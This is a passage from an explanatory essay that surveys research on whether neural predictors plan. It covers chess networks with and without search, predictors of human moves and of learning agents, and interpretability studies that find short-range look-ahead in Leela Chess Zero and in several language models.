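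The network had learned something that carried over to new boards. Memorised positions can't explain the result, because only 1.33% of the puzzle positions appeared in the training data, and almost every full game soon reaches positions that are in no database.

The network had help from Stockfish in some winning positions, which weakens the conclusion that it played without any planning. A mate in three and a mate in five both count as a 100% chance of winning, so the network's estimates are the same for both, and it may keep switching plans and never finish the game. When its five best moves all had an estimated chance above 99%, Ruoss and colleagues had Stockfish confirm this and then choose among them. The maze table doesn't have this problem because its distances fall with every correct step, and builders of chess tablebases store distances for the same reason.

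A program without tree search may still look ahead inside its network. Ruoss and colleagues suggest that successive layers could carry out successive steps of a search. Among smaller networks with equal numbers of parameters, those with 2 layers solved 54.7% of puzzles, those with 4 solved 40.5%, those with 8 solved 79.5% and those with 16 solved 81.3%. More layers would help an internal search, but they would also help a network recognise complicated patterns, so these figures don't show whether the networks search. Other researchers have since found signs of look-ahead inside Leela's network.

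The training also differs from predicting text. A game record contains the moves the players chose, but no values for the moves they rejected. Ruoss and colleagues compared two small networks, one trained only on Stockfish's best moves and the other on its action-values, with 40 million examples each. The network trained on moves was about 250 rating points weaker. A predictor of game records can therefore learn to play well, but it gets less information from each position than a network trained on action-values.

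Better network designs have since further reduced the need for search. Later in 2024, Daniel Monroe and the Leela team described ChessFormer, a transformer adapted specifically to chess. Ruoss and colleagues report that it outperforms their own networks at a similar size and with less computation.

### Was the planning only done earlier?

Defenders of the claim can reply that the network only compresses planning that another system had to do. Stockfish searched for the equivalent of 24 years to label the positions, and a tablebase exists only because a program worked through trillions of them. *Beren's "Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimisation"*, DragonGod's summary of Millidge's post, similarly argues that an amortised system usually learns a solution that a direct optimiser has already found.

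The reply is right about the chess results but goes too far as a general rule, because a system can learn long-run values without any planner. Sutton and Barto's chapter describes the simplest method, which is to record what followed each situation and take the average. Suppose people wander through the maze at random, and we record how long they take to reach the exit from each cell. The averages are longer than the shortest distances, since random walkers waste many steps. But a walker who always moves to the adjacent cell with the lowest average will do better than the random ones. We can then average the improved walker's times and use them to improve again. Repeating this often enough leads to the optimal values, although no walker ever considers more than one step at a time.

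Retrograde analysis also works in single steps, linking each position to those one move away. It never follows a 517-move win from start to finish. Whether this counts as planning is partly a matter of definition, but either way the analysis took place before the prediction.

When the planning happens matters because the claim is about what the predictor needs when it predicts. If the answer is already in its parameters, the predictor can be right without planning, however much planning went into producing the data. The earlier planning therefore doesn't show that the predictor itself must plan on familiar problems. But stored answers are only enough if the earlier work covers the problem at hand, either directly or through patterns that carry over.

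### New problems

The 100 distances work for only one maze. Suppose every new maze is a 10 by 10 grid in which each cell is either open or blocked. There are 2^100 such mazes, or about 1.3 × 10^30. At 700 bits per maze, tables for all of them would be about six billion billion times the size of the seven-piece chess tables. Many of these mazes are uninteresting because blocked cells cut off the exit. But even if we require a clear corridor of 19 cells along two edges, the other 81 cells can vary freely, which leaves 2^81 mazes, or about 2.4 × 10^24.

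A learned function could handle many mazes without a table. It might learn, for instance, that dead ends are bad and that moving towards the exit usually helps. The hard mazes are those where a small, distant detail changes the answer. If the walker starts at the middle of a long wall with a single gap at one end, the best first step depends entirely on which end has the gap, and the nearby cells don't show which end that is. With more walls, the answer also depends on whether the route beyond the gap is open.

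To be right on all such mazes, a predictor has to work out how each maze connects the walker to the exit. It could try routes forward from the walker or compute distances backward from the exit. Both count as look-ahead if the predictor does them at the time of prediction.

Even when a chess position is new, the rules are the same and similar structures have appeared in millions of games. A good estimate of a position also usually gives a good move. Both facts help explain why a network could play so well using stored evaluations. The same network would have no stored values for a game with newly invented rules, whereas a program that searches could start playing once given the rules. Millidge similarly contrasts a search program, which needs only the rules of chess and a great deal of computation, with an amortised player, which needs millions of games.

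The "hard consequentialist problems" in the claim therefore have to be new in ways that change the right next step and that learned patterns don't capture. Distant consequences alone aren't enough. The target also has to solve the problems, since otherwise the text contains no solution to predict, and the solution has to affect the log loss enough that a predictor that stays uncertain does clearly worse. An engineer designing an ordinary road bridge makes choices with consequences decades away, but many earlier designs show what those choices look like. An engineer tracing an unfamiliar fault through a new machine may plan only an hour ahead and still be much harder to predict without look-ahead.

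### Whether a stored value is myopic

Strictly speaking, a predictor that uses stored long-run values isn't computing myopically, because those values represent the future. The number 18 in the maze table represents 18 future steps, and a winning percentage represents the rest of a game. Everything above is therefore compatible with the weaker claim that good predictors must represent something about the future. But a predictor using stored values doesn't consider particular futures or compare plans, which are the features of non-myopic computation that worry safety researchers.

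Even this weak version of the claim is not strictly true. The table with one best direction per cell contains no distances and represents nothing beyond the next step, yet it produces the same route. The predictor can use the table without any information about the future, although whoever made it needed that information. The distinction between storing best moves and computing long-run values is harder to draw for a large network, because one trained only to name the best move may well compute those values in the process.

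The network that Ruoss and colleagues trained also has a myopic objective, since its training doesn't reward it for later moves or for winning. It still plays towards distant goals because its training labels contain Stockfish's estimates of the distant future.

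## Experiments on predicting players and learning agents

If stored evaluations are enough to play strong chess, they may also be enough to predict how people play it. Several research groups have tested a similar idea by training a network on recorded games and measuring how often its most probable move matches the person's. They then check whether adding a search through possible continuations improves the match rate. The network may already look ahead within its layers, so these experiments measure only the benefit of extra look-ahead.

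### Ordinary chess players

McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg (2020), in *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, describe Maia, a neural network that predicts the moves of human chess players at a particular skill level. They sorted games from Lichess by the players' ratings into nine bands, from 1100–1199 to 1900–1999. The average rating on the site was 1525, and about one player in ten was above 2000. They trained a separate version of Maia on 12 million games for each band. In testing, they left out the first ten half-moves of each game, which many players know by heart, and moves made with less than 30 seconds left on the clock.

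Each version of Maia predicted players near its own level best. The version trained on the weakest band reached 50.8% accuracy, and the one trained on the strongest reached 52.9%. Strong chess engines did worse. Stockfish chose the human move 33% to 41% of the time, depending on the players' level and how many half-moves deep it could search, and Leela's best version reached 46%. An engine picks the move it rates highest, whether or not people tend to play it. Maia also predicted serious mistakes better than Leela did.

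The Stockfish figures bear on Kulveit's idea of predicting mistakes by running the process behind them, because people's mistakes don't look like those of an engine that stops at a fixed depth. If weak players just searched less deeply, a shallow Stockfish should predict them best, but the deeper versions predicted players of almost every level better, and a version limited to five half-moves did worse than one limited to a single half-move. A person probably considers only a few moves and overlooks the rest, and a network can learn from the games which ones people overlook.

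Maia uses no search. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg tried adding Monte Carlo tree search, the method AlphaZero uses. Each rollout of the search follows one line of moves to a position it hasn't examined yet. The network estimates who is winning there, and the search uses the estimate to update its ratings of the moves that led to that position. With ten rollouts per move, Maia's accuracy fell by 5 to 10 percentage points, and further rollouts made no difference. Taken alone, this suggests that planning makes a predictor of ordinary players worse.

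### Search that stays close to human habits

A search can also hurt prediction because it gives too little weight to what people usually do. Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, treat prediction as a compromise between good moves and habitual ones. They look for the move probabilities π that maximise

Σ π(a) Q(a) − λ D(π‖τ)

Here Q(a) is the search's estimate of how good move a is, and τ is the *imitation policy*, the set of probabilities given by a network trained only to predict human moves. D is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, Σ π(a) ln(π(a)/τ(a)), which is zero when the two sets of probabilities agree and grows as they move apart. The number λ sets the price of departing from human habit. The best compromise makes π(a) proportional to

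τ(a) e^(Q(a)/λ)

so the prediction starts from habit and multiplies each move's probability by a factor that grows with its value.

In the pawn ending where White wins by pushing a pawn to b6, suppose again that seven in ten players find the move, that the imitation policy gives b6 a probability of only 0.2, and that the search correctly rates b6 as a win (value 1) and every other move as a draw (value 0). With λ at 0.45, the probability of b6 rises from 0.2 to 0.7, and the expected log loss falls from 1.19 to 0.61. With λ at 0.1, the probability rises to 0.9998 and the expected loss to 2.58, more than twice the loss without search. The loss is so high because the prediction gives almost no probability to the moves that three in ten players choose, even though the search evaluates the position correctly.

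For chess and Go, Jacob and colleagues used ordinary Monte Carlo tree search because it already approximately solves a problem of this kind, with the divergence measured in the opposite direction. One of its parameters plays the same role as λ, and they ran 50 rollouts per move at several values of that parameter. For chess they used the existing Maia networks. For Go they trained a network on about 73,000 professional games and tested it on about 6,500 later ones.

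| Players to predict | Network alone | With search, best setting | With search, weakest pull towards habit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess, rated 1100–1199 | 51.1% | 51.3% | 47.4% |
| Chess, rated 1500–1599 | 52.4% | 52.9% | 50.1% |
| Chess, rated 1900–1999 | 53.2% | 54.3% | 52.4% |
| Go professionals | 57.8% | 58.5% | 57.1% |

The last column largely explains the earlier result. According to Jacob and colleagues, the Maia experiment used a standard engine's search settings, which are meant for winning games. Search with settings like these lowers prediction accuracy, most of all for the weakest players. With a stronger pull towards habit, the same kind of search improves predictions for every group in the table.

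### Stronger players and slower games

The benefit of search grows with the strength of the chess players, from 0.2 percentage points in the lowest band to 1.1 in the highest. The best setting also gives more weight to small differences in value when the players are stronger. Jacob and colleagues suggest that this is because stronger players plan more deeply and respond to finer differences.

Ratings reflect pattern recognition as well as planning. Thinking time isolates planning somewhat better, because players with similar ratings can plan further in slower games. For players rated 1900–1999, search added 0.8 points in games with three minutes per player, 1.7 points with ten minutes, and 2.2 points with fifteen minutes plus fifteen seconds per move. For players rated 1500–1599, it added 0.2 points in three-minute games and 0.7 in ten-minute games. The figures for the slowest games are rough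 because there were few such games, but the trend supports the idea that look-ahead helps a predictor when the target is also looking ahead.

Even the largest of these gains is small. Accuracy counts only the predictor's first choice, so log loss better measures what training would reward. Search lowered log loss from 1.440 to 1.418 for chess players rated 1900–1999 and from 1.388 to 1.359 for Go professionals. The chess gain is 0.022 nats per move. A predictor would gain about as much by finding, once every hundred moves, a deep move it would otherwise have missed, if each such move gained it the 2.4 nats estimated earlier for masters.

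The search setting that raised accuracy by 1.1 percentage points had a far larger effect on playing strength. When the Maia version for the highest rating band played itself with search on one side only, that side scored 88%, equivalent to a gap of nearly 350 rating points. Log loss averages over all moves, although a few moves decide most games.

*Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (Zhang, Jacob and colleagues, 2024) shows the same contrast. Its system, Allie, is a transformer with 355 million parameters that treats a chess game as a text in which each move is one token. Allie was trained on 91 million fast games from Lichess, with both players' ratings given at the start of each game. It predicts the next move, how long the player will think, and who will win.

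Allie predicted 55.7% of human moves without any search. On the same test, the best-matching version of Maia predicted 51.6%, and OpenAI's GPT-3.5, a language model not trained specially for chess, predicted 53.7% from the written moves. GPT-3.5 is much larger than Allie and may have been trained on more chess games, so the comparison isn't fair. Still, the result shows that a general text predictor can learn to predict human chess moves about as well as specialised networks of its time.

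Adding search to Allie raised its accuracy only from 55.7% to 55.9%. Allie already led Maia by four points without search, because it used a different network trained on the full sequence of moves and a much larger collection of games. The effect of search varied between players. It improved Allie's predictions for those rated 2300 and above, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that search is crucial for modelling experts.

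Search mattered much more when Allie played games. Against opponents rated 2500, roughly grandmaster level, Allie without search performed like a player rated 2136, even though the researchers had set it to imitate a 2500-rated player. Part of the shortfall came from picking moves at random in proportion to their probabilities, which occasionally produces a bad move. But a version that always played the most probable move of a 2500-rated player performed at only 2260.

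Zhang and colleagues then added a search that ran longer on positions where Allie predicted a person would think longer. With an average of 50 rollouts per move, this version had a performance rating of 2528, compared with 2318 for a version that used 50 rollouts on every move. Varying the search length therefore made Allie a much better match for strong opponents, but overall prediction accuracy was 55.9% with either kind of search.

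Other work on human chess prediction includes *Maia-2* (2024), which presents a single unified model. *A Behavior-Based Knowledge Representation Improves Prediction of Players' Moves in Chess* (2025), whose full title claims a 25% improvement, argues for modelling the thinking behind a player's decisions, which Maia doesn't do explicitly. That improvement is over Maia, but Allie had already predicted human moves more accurately than Maia, so the 25% doesn't measure progress beyond Allie.

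Search doesn't improve prediction in every kind of strategic game. Jacob and colleagues also tried to predict people playing Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players move at the same time, in a version without messages between players. Their search looked one turn ahead and weighed the players' likely orders against each other. At the setting that kept it closest to human habit, it scored about 1.4 times as high in play as the imitation policy but predicted people's orders only about as well. One possible reason is that looking one turn ahead isn't enough. Another is that the value of an order depends on what six other people do, and the imitation policy may already contain most of what the search could add.

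### Agents that are still learning

A chess player's skill changes slowly, so a predictor can treat it as fixed during a game. But when an agent is learning a new task by trial and error, its next action depends on what it has already tried.

Laskin, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*, trained transformers to predict the actions of learning agents. They ran standard reinforcement learning algorithms on many separate tasks and saved each agent's whole history as it improved. A transformer then learned to predict each action from the observations, actions and rewards before it. The training loss was log loss on the actions, with no term for earning rewards.

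One of the tasks, Dark Room, is a 9 by 9 grid with a goal the agent can't see. The agent knows its position and gets a reward when it reaches the goal. After 20 steps it returns to the centre and starts again with the goal in the same place. A harder version hides a key and a door, which gives 6,561 combinations of positions. Fewer than 2,000 of these appeared in training.

Laskin and colleagues then let the trained transformer act in new tasks, giving it its own past actions and their results as input. It searched for the goal, found it, and did better in later episodes, although its parameters never changed. In the task with the key and door, it performed close to optimally, even though most of the key and door combinations were not in its training data.

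Two comparisons test whether the transformer had learned how to improve or was only copying skilled behaviour. In the first, Laskin and colleagues trained another transformer in the same way, but only on the actions of agents that had already mastered their tasks. In most settings it failed to explore or improve. In the second, they gave both transformers a record of mediocre play to start from. The one trained on experts continued at roughly the same level, while the one trained on learning histories improved until its play was nearly optimal. It had learned to continue the process of improvement, but to do so it needed a context long enough to include some improvement, about two to four episodes in a test of different lengths.

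The transformer learned new tasks in fewer steps than the algorithms it had imitated. This makes sense because those algorithms pooled experience from many agents running in parallel, so each agent's history shows faster progress than its own experience could have produced. In another test, Laskin and colleagues kept only every tenth episode of a history, which also makes the recorded agent appear to learn faster. The original algorithms still did slightly better in the end.

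None of this required the transformer to look ahead, because its targets didn't do so either. The algorithms that Laskin and colleagues used for the grid tasks choose actions from learned policies, without considering possible futures. For a simpler task, a row of slot machines with unknown payouts, the target was a rule known as UCB. A common form of this rule adds a bonus to each machine's average payout so far,

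average + √(2 ln t / n)

where t is the number of plays in total and n the number on that machine. After 100 plays, a machine with an average of 0.6 from 50 plays scores 1.03, and one with an average of 0.5 from 5 plays scores 1.86. The rule picks the second machine, which it has hardly tried. This looks like an investment in information, but it takes only a short calculation about the past, and a predictor can reproduce it by doing the same calculation.

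*Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Xie et al., 2023) trains a Decision-Pretrained Transformer to predict the best action in a situation, given a record of someone's experience in the same task. That record may consist entirely of random actions. In effect, the transformer is predicting an expert who knows where the goal is, and it has to work out the goal's location from the record.

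In a 10 by 10 version of Dark Room, Lee and colleagues tested the transformer on 20 goals that weren't in its training data. Given records of random wandering with an average total reward of 1.1, it earned an average of 61.5. If a record included even one visit to the goal, the transformer went straight there. When it started with an empty record and gathered its own experience, it solved new tasks faster on average than Algorithm Distillation.

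This transformer was never trained to imitate exploration, yet it explored about as well as rules designed for exploration. The reason is easiest to see with the slot machines. Suppose the record so far suggests a 60% chance that machine A is the best, a 30% chance that it is B and a 10% chance that it is one of the others. These are then also the correct probabilities for which machine the expert would play. If the transformer samples its action from these probabilities, it plays B 30% of the time and learns more about B, whereas it could get stuck on A if it always played the most probable machine.

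Statisticians call this strategy posterior sampling. The agent picks one hypothesis about the task at random, in proportion to how probable it is given the evidence, and does what would be best if it were true. Lee and colleagues prove that their method is equivalent to posterior sampling if the transformer matches its training distribution exactly and the training procedure is slightly modified. The agent explores because it chooses actions at random, in proportion to how likely each is to be the best one now, although exploration normally seems to require foresight because its benefits come later.

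So this transformer acquired a process of improvement by predicting experts whose knowledge it lacked, whereas the one trained on learning histories took over its process from its targets. It could also outperform the agents that supplied its records. In one experiment, the machines' payouts followed a hidden common pattern. The agent that had gathered the experience ignored this pattern, but the transformer learned to use it and did clearly better. Training requires someone to supply the best actions, although Lee and colleagues found that actions from another trained agent worked nearly as well.

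The tasks of Laskin and Lee are new only in that the goal's location is unknown. Once the predictor has found the goal, reaching it across an open grid takes almost no planning. In one variant, Lee and colleagues gave the transformer demonstrations of two routes, along with a third task that neither route solved, and it combined parts of both into a route to the new goal. This is closer to planning, but on a small scale.

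### Assuming that people plan

People predict one another all the time, often from very little evidence. Someone who walks to the kitchen and reaches for a high shelf probably wants what is on the shelf, and an observer can infer this without ever having seen that person in that kitchen. Chris Baker, Rebecca Saxe and Joshua Tenenbaum proposed a mathematical model of such inferences in *Action Understanding as Inverse Planning* (2009). The observer assumes that others plan more or less rationally, and works backwards from their actions to their goals with Bayes' rule:

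P(goal | steps) ∝ P(steps | goal) × P(goal)

The middle term requires a model of how someone with a given goal would act. In inverse planning, the modelled person usually moves closer to the goal but sometimes makes a mistake, and worse mistakes are less likely. Suppose a walker in a maze is heading for exit A or exit B, which are equally probable at first. In the model, a step that shortens the route to the walker's exit is 7.4 times as likely as a step that lengthens it. One step towards A and away from B raises the probability of A to 88%, and a second raises it to 98%. The observer can then predict the rest of the route.

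The model of the walker has the same mathematical form as the compromise that Jacob and colleagues use. If the imitation policy gives all moves equal probability, their formula describes a planner that makes worse mistakes less often. Their chess predictor also uses human habits learned from millions of games. The inverse planner has no such data and relies on the assumption of rationality instead.

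Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum showed people animated figures moving through simple mazes and asked where the figures were heading. Models based on inverse planning predicted these judgements well, which supports the view that people understand others as planners, at least in simple settings. It is weaker evidence of how they do so, because the model needs only the length of the route to each possible goal, which an observer could get from memory as well as from look-ahead.

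Whether an observer has to look ahead depends on how new the situation is. An observer who knows the maze with the long wall remembers that the way out starts by leading away from the exit. One who has only just seen a map has to look ahead on the walker's behalf, tracing the route before the walker's first step makes sense.

Neither the chess experiments nor the hidden-goal experiments reproduce this situation. Chess players may plan far ahead, but the predictor has already learned chess from millions of examples. In the hidden-goal experiments, the goals are new to the predictor but easy to reach. A closer test would be to have a predictor, with and without added search, predict the moves of strong players in a game whose rules it has just been given.

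## Look-ahead found inside networks trained to predict

The chess experiments left open whether a predictor looks ahead inside its network, between reading a position and giving its probabilities. Researchers investigate this by studying the numbers the network computes in between. They have found look-ahead in several networks, but only over short distances, and the evidence is stronger for chess than for language.

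### Probes and interventions

A transformer processes its input in layers, and each layer produces a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. A *probe* is a small model trained to predict something from the activations alone. For example, researchers might record a language model's activations at the end of a couplet's first line and train a probe to predict the word that the model will put at the end of the second line. If the probe succeeds on new couplets, the activations contain information about that word.

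A model may never use the information that a probe finds about its later output. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) gives the example of a model that writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could probably predict many of the later numbers, although continuing the series takes no planning. Similarly, if the first line of a couplet ends in "fright", the activations just after it will probably carry some trace of that sound. A probe can then predict "night", even if no later part of the network uses the trace.

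In an *intervention*, researchers change a network's activations and measure the effect on its output. In activation patching, they run the network on two inputs and copy some activations from the first run into the second. If the second run's output moves towards the first's, the network was using the information in those activations. This is stronger evidence than a successful probe because it tests cause and effect. Researchers still need to compare the result with similar changes elsewhere in the network, because a large enough disturbance anywhere can spoil the output.

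Look-ahead also requires the later step to influence an earlier one. If a model represents "night" in advance but uses it only at the end of the line, the representation hasn't affected the words in between. Hanna and Ameisen call it *forward planning* when a representation of a later word causes the model to produce that word, and *backward planning* when it also causes the model to choose earlier words that lead up to it. After "The capital of Texas", a model may already represent "Austin", but it would write "is" next anyway, so this is only forward planning. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) likewise requires the activations to encode a later token and influence it, and by its criteria the tokens in between should change as well.

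### A chess network that predicts a search

Some of the best evidence comes from the policy network of Leela Chess Zero, which assigns a probability to every legal move. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies a version with 15 layers and about 109 million parameters. Its developers trained it to match the results of tree searches by an earlier Leela model. It therefore predicts a system that plans ahead, but it receives only the position as input and produces its output in a single pass. A slightly smaller version reached a rating of over 2600 on Lichess without search.

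Leela's network treats each of the 64 squares as a token, so it has separate activations for each square. Jenner and colleagues could therefore look for signs of a future move in the activations for the squares it involves.

"Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network" tests Leela on positions meant to be hard to solve by recognising patterns. They were drawn from 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with a single winning move and a known best continuation. Puzzles were removed if a much weaker network, with 390,000 parameters, gave any of the winning side's moves a probability above 10%. Leela also had to give each of those moves at least 50%, and the opponent's reply had to be fairly obvious. About 22,500 puzzles remained.

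In one of the puzzles, White's only winning move is to put a knight on g6, where a pawn captures it. On the third half-move, White's rook gives checkmate on h4. If Leela looks ahead, information about the rook on h4 should affect the probability it gives to the knight move.

To test this, Jenner and colleagues altered each puzzle by adding, removing or moving one piece. They chose changes that made Leela reject the original winning move but hardly affected the weaker network. They then copied the activations for one square in one layer from the altered position into Leela's run on the original. They measured the effect in log odds, ln(p/(1−p)), where p is the probability of the correct move.

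In the tenth layer, patching the square where the third half-move lands lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. With the altered square and the square where the first move lands also excluded, the largest effect among the remaining 61 squares in each puzzle averaged only 0.55. Leela was therefore using information about a later move to choose the present one.

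Jenner and colleagues also found parts of the network that carry this information. An attention head moves information between tokens, or in Leela between squares. One of Leela's 360 heads often moves information from the landing square of the third half-move to that of the first. Deleting this connection, one of about 1.5 million, lowered the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles.

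Other heads follow the moves of a knight, bishop or rook. They seem to help Leela assess what a piece could do from the square it will reach on the third half-move. In puzzles with a longer continuation, Jenner and colleagues blocked this information in the heads for that piece. The log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of cases, whereas blocking it in the heads for other pieces had little effect.

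Finally, a probe that was given the landing square of the first move predicted the third half-move correctly 92% of the time. The same kind of probe was correct only 15% of the time on a copy of the network with random parameters. Jenner and colleagues describe this as predicting a move two turns ahead, meaning the player's own next move after one reply by the opponent.

The 92% applies only to puzzles that Leela solves and that have one clear continuation, so it doesn't measure how often Leela looks ahead in ordinary positions. In 83% of the selected puzzles, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually to capture a sacrificed piece, compared with 47% of the original puzzles. The effects were generally much weaker where the squares differed. Jenner and colleagues followed only one line of play in each puzzle and didn't test whether Leela compares several lines,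 as a search does. They don't claim to know exactly how its look-ahead works.

Look-ahead inside a network doesn't always decide its move. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) argues that learned priors (expectations acquired in training) override look-ahead in a chess-playing network.

Even with these limits, the result shows that training a network to predict a planner can produce look-ahead inside it without anyone designing it. The result also weakens the chess results of Ruoss and colleagues as evidence for stored evaluations. Their network is about as strong as this version of Leela, and Jenner and colleagues suggest that it may also have learned to look ahead internally.

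But the result doesn't show that prediction requires look-ahead. Most of the 900,000 puzzles were excluded because a network about 280 times smaller than Leela already gave the winning moves a reasonable probability. That network could presumably find many of them by recognising patterns. Internal look-ahead may matter mainly for the minority of positions where pattern recognition fails, as we would expect if training rewards look-ahead mainly there.

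### Choosing a rhyme before writing the line

The best-known evidence for language models comes from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), a study of Anthropic's small commercial model Claude 3.5 Haiku by the company's own researchers. Given the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Haiku continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". It might have written the second line without a plan and found a rhyme at the end, or chosen "rabbit" first and written towards it.

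To distinguish these possibilities, the researchers built a more readable approximation of the model. It describes the activations using 30 million *features*, many of which respond to a recognisable concept, such as a particular word. At the line break, before Haiku began the second line, features for both "rabbit" and "habit" were active.

When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the "rabbit" features in Haiku itself, it wrote a line ending in "habit" instead. Words in the middle of the line changed too. The "rabbit" features had also helped produce "like", which introduces the comparison with a rabbit. This meets the condition for backward planning. Changing the same features at other tokens had no effect on the final word.

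The researchers then added features for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break in a random sample of 25 poems. Haiku ended the next line with the added word in 70% of cases. For example, after "The silver moon casts its gentle light", Haiku originally wrote "Illuminating the peaceful night", but with "green" added it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green".

The 70% measures how reliably Haiku could write towards a word the researchers supplied, not how often it chooses one itself. Lindsey and colleagues found features for a planned word in only about half of the poems they examined. In the others, Haiku may not have planned, or their method may have missed the features. They report that the method gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that their published examples are cases where it worked.

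Anthropic trained Haiku first to predict text and then to work as an assistant. The study doesn't show which stage produced the planning.

This matters because planning probably helps a model more when it writes a couplet than when it predicts one. A model that writes its own line must continue from the words it has already written, so the couplet fails if those words don't lead to a rhyme. A model that predicts a poet's finished couplet is given the poet's own words at each step, so it can wait until the last word to work out the rhyme. Planning could still help it predict the middle of the line, since the poet chose those words to lead up to a rhyme. But the poet usually had several rhymes to choose from, so the gain is probably small on most words.

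### Articles and couplets in open models

Hanna and Ameisen looked for similar planning in the activations of five open-weight Qwen-3 models, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. One task was to choose between "a" and "an", which a reader had tried informally on GPT-3 with descriptions of zoo animals. The sentence "Someone who handles financial records is" should continue with "an", because the word after it is "accountant".

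The two smallest models always chose "a". Performance improved with size, and the 14-billion-parameter model chose "an" in more than 80% of the cases that called for it. Hanna and Ameisen found features for the expected noun and set them to zero, which made "an" less likely. When a model had wrongly chosen "a", they multiplied those features by five, which made "an" much more likely. This worked even in the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, which often chose the wrong article.

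Changing the noun's features while leaving the text alone gives much better evidence that the expected noun affects the article than the GPT-3 test does. The change had almost no effect when the correct article was "a". Since "a" is far more common than "an", a model can usually get it right from stored frequencies, so the noun matters mainly when the correct article is "an".

A related task shows that a model can have information about a later word without using it to choose an earlier one. Given a sentence in which all but one of a group of dogs leave, the smaller models often continued with "there are 1 dog", which has the right number but the wrong verb. The 8-billion-parameter and 14-billion-parameter models used "is" every time.

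Rhyming couplets gave weaker results. The 14-billion-parameter model produced a full rhyme about 60% of the time. At the end of the first line, Hanna and Ameisen weakened the features for the original rhyme and strengthened those for a different one. The larger models then ended the second line with the new rhyme about 40% of the time, so the features influenced the ending.

Hanna and Ameisen then tested whether the words in between led up to the new rhyme. They removed the last word from both the altered and original lines and let the model finish each one, while still pushing it towards the new rhyme. It reached that rhyme about equally often from both. The model was keeping track of a rhyme but doing little to prepare for it. They found some exceptions in short phrases, such as a feature for "night" that might become active just before the model wrote "in the night". They conclude that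 planning several tokens ahead is rare even in the 14-billion-parameter model.

*Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) tested couplets in three families of open models, Qwen3, Google's Gemma-3 and Meta's Llama-3, with up to 70 billion parameters. The choice of method strongly affected the results. In the largest model of each family, a probe could predict the rhyme from the activations at the line break, about eight tokens before the model wrote it. In Gemma-3, this probe's advantage over one on the first word of the new line grew from 11 percentage points in the 1-billion-parameter model to 38 in the 27-billion-parameter model.

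But when Ma and Rui patched the activations at the line break with those from a couplet with a different rhyme, only the 27-billion-parameter Gemma model switched to the other rhyme, in up to 63% of samples. In all the others, including the 70-billion-parameter Llama model, patching the line break had almost no effect, while patching the last word of the first line did change the rhyme. These models seem to look back at a word like "fright" when they produce the rhyme. The probe did find information at the line break, but these models weren't relying on it.

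The 63% comes from only five pairs of prompts with 20 samples each, and Ma and Rui give a 95% confidence interval of 48% to 78%. Most of the effect passes through five attention heads, which copy the rhyme from the last word to the line break. The test measured whether the final word rhymed, so it doesn't show whether Gemma also adapts the words in between, as Haiku did.

*What's the Plan?* (Maar et al., 2026) tested many models with a simpler intervention. Adding a chosen set of numbers to a model's activations could change a later rhyme or the answer to a question. Maar and colleagues see parallels with the planning found in Haiku. According to Ma and Rui, however, most of the open models of up to 30 billion parameters in that work keep the relevant information at the last word of the first line. An intervention there is weaker evidence of planning, because changing the model's record of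 the word it has to rhyme with should change the rhyme whether or not the model plans.

Planning of this kind therefore seems to increase with size within a family, but size alone doesn't explain the differences. The 27-billion-parameter Gemma model used the line break, and the much larger Llama model didn't. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that a model learns to plan only after exhausting simpler ways to reduce its loss. They also suggest that training a model on the results of its own output encourages planning more, because a bad start then leads to a worse result. That might help explain Haiku's stronger results, but none of these studies separates the effect of such training from differences in size and design.

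### Preparing for later tokens

*Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) describes two possible reasons why a model's activations contain information about later tokens. In *pre-caching*, the model computes something that is useless for the present token because it is likely to help later. With *breadcrumbs*, the model computes only what helps with the present token, and the same information happens to be useful later.

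Wu and colleagues separated pre-caching from breadcrumbs by changing the training. Their myopic training blocked the signal from later predictions back to earlier processing, so each step learned only to predict its own next token. Later steps could still read the earlier activations. If breadcrumbs are enough, a model trained this way should do about as well as an ordinary one. Any extra loss, which they call the *myopia gap*, measures the benefit of pre-caching.

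They first built an artificial task in which pre-caching should help a great deal. The model reads a series of random numbers x₁, x₂, x₃ and so on. At each step it usually just has to repeat the current number. With probability p, it must instead give

sin(10xₙ₋₁) + sin(10xₙ₋₂) + … + sin(10xₙ₋₁₀)

A small two-layer network would have difficulty computing ten sines at once. It can much more easily compute one sine each time a number arrives and store it in case a later step needs it.

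Ordinary training produced this strategy even when p was only 0.01. The chance that a given sine would ever be needed was then 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or less than 10%. The ordinary network had an error of 0.096 and the myopic one 1.10, compared with 1.26 for always answering zero. So transformers can learn to prepare for later steps even if the preparation is usually unnecessary.

For natural language, Wu and colleagues trained GPT-2, a model with 124 million parameters, from scratch in several ways.

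| Training | What the model can use from earlier tokens | Loss (nats per token) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Activations shaped partly by later predictions | 3.28 |
| Myopic | Activations shaped only by the prediction made at that point | 3.40 |
| Locally myopic | Activations supplied by the finished ordinary model | 3.26 |
| Current token only | Nothing | 5.33 |

The myopia gap is 0.12 nats, about 6% of the 2.05 nats that the ordinary model gains from earlier text. The other 94% doesn't require deliberate preparation for later tokens. The locally myopic model receives the ordinary model's earlier activations but can use all its capacity for the present token, and its loss is only 0.02 nats lower than the ordinary model's. At this size, then, preparing for later tokens takes up little of the ordinary model's capacity.

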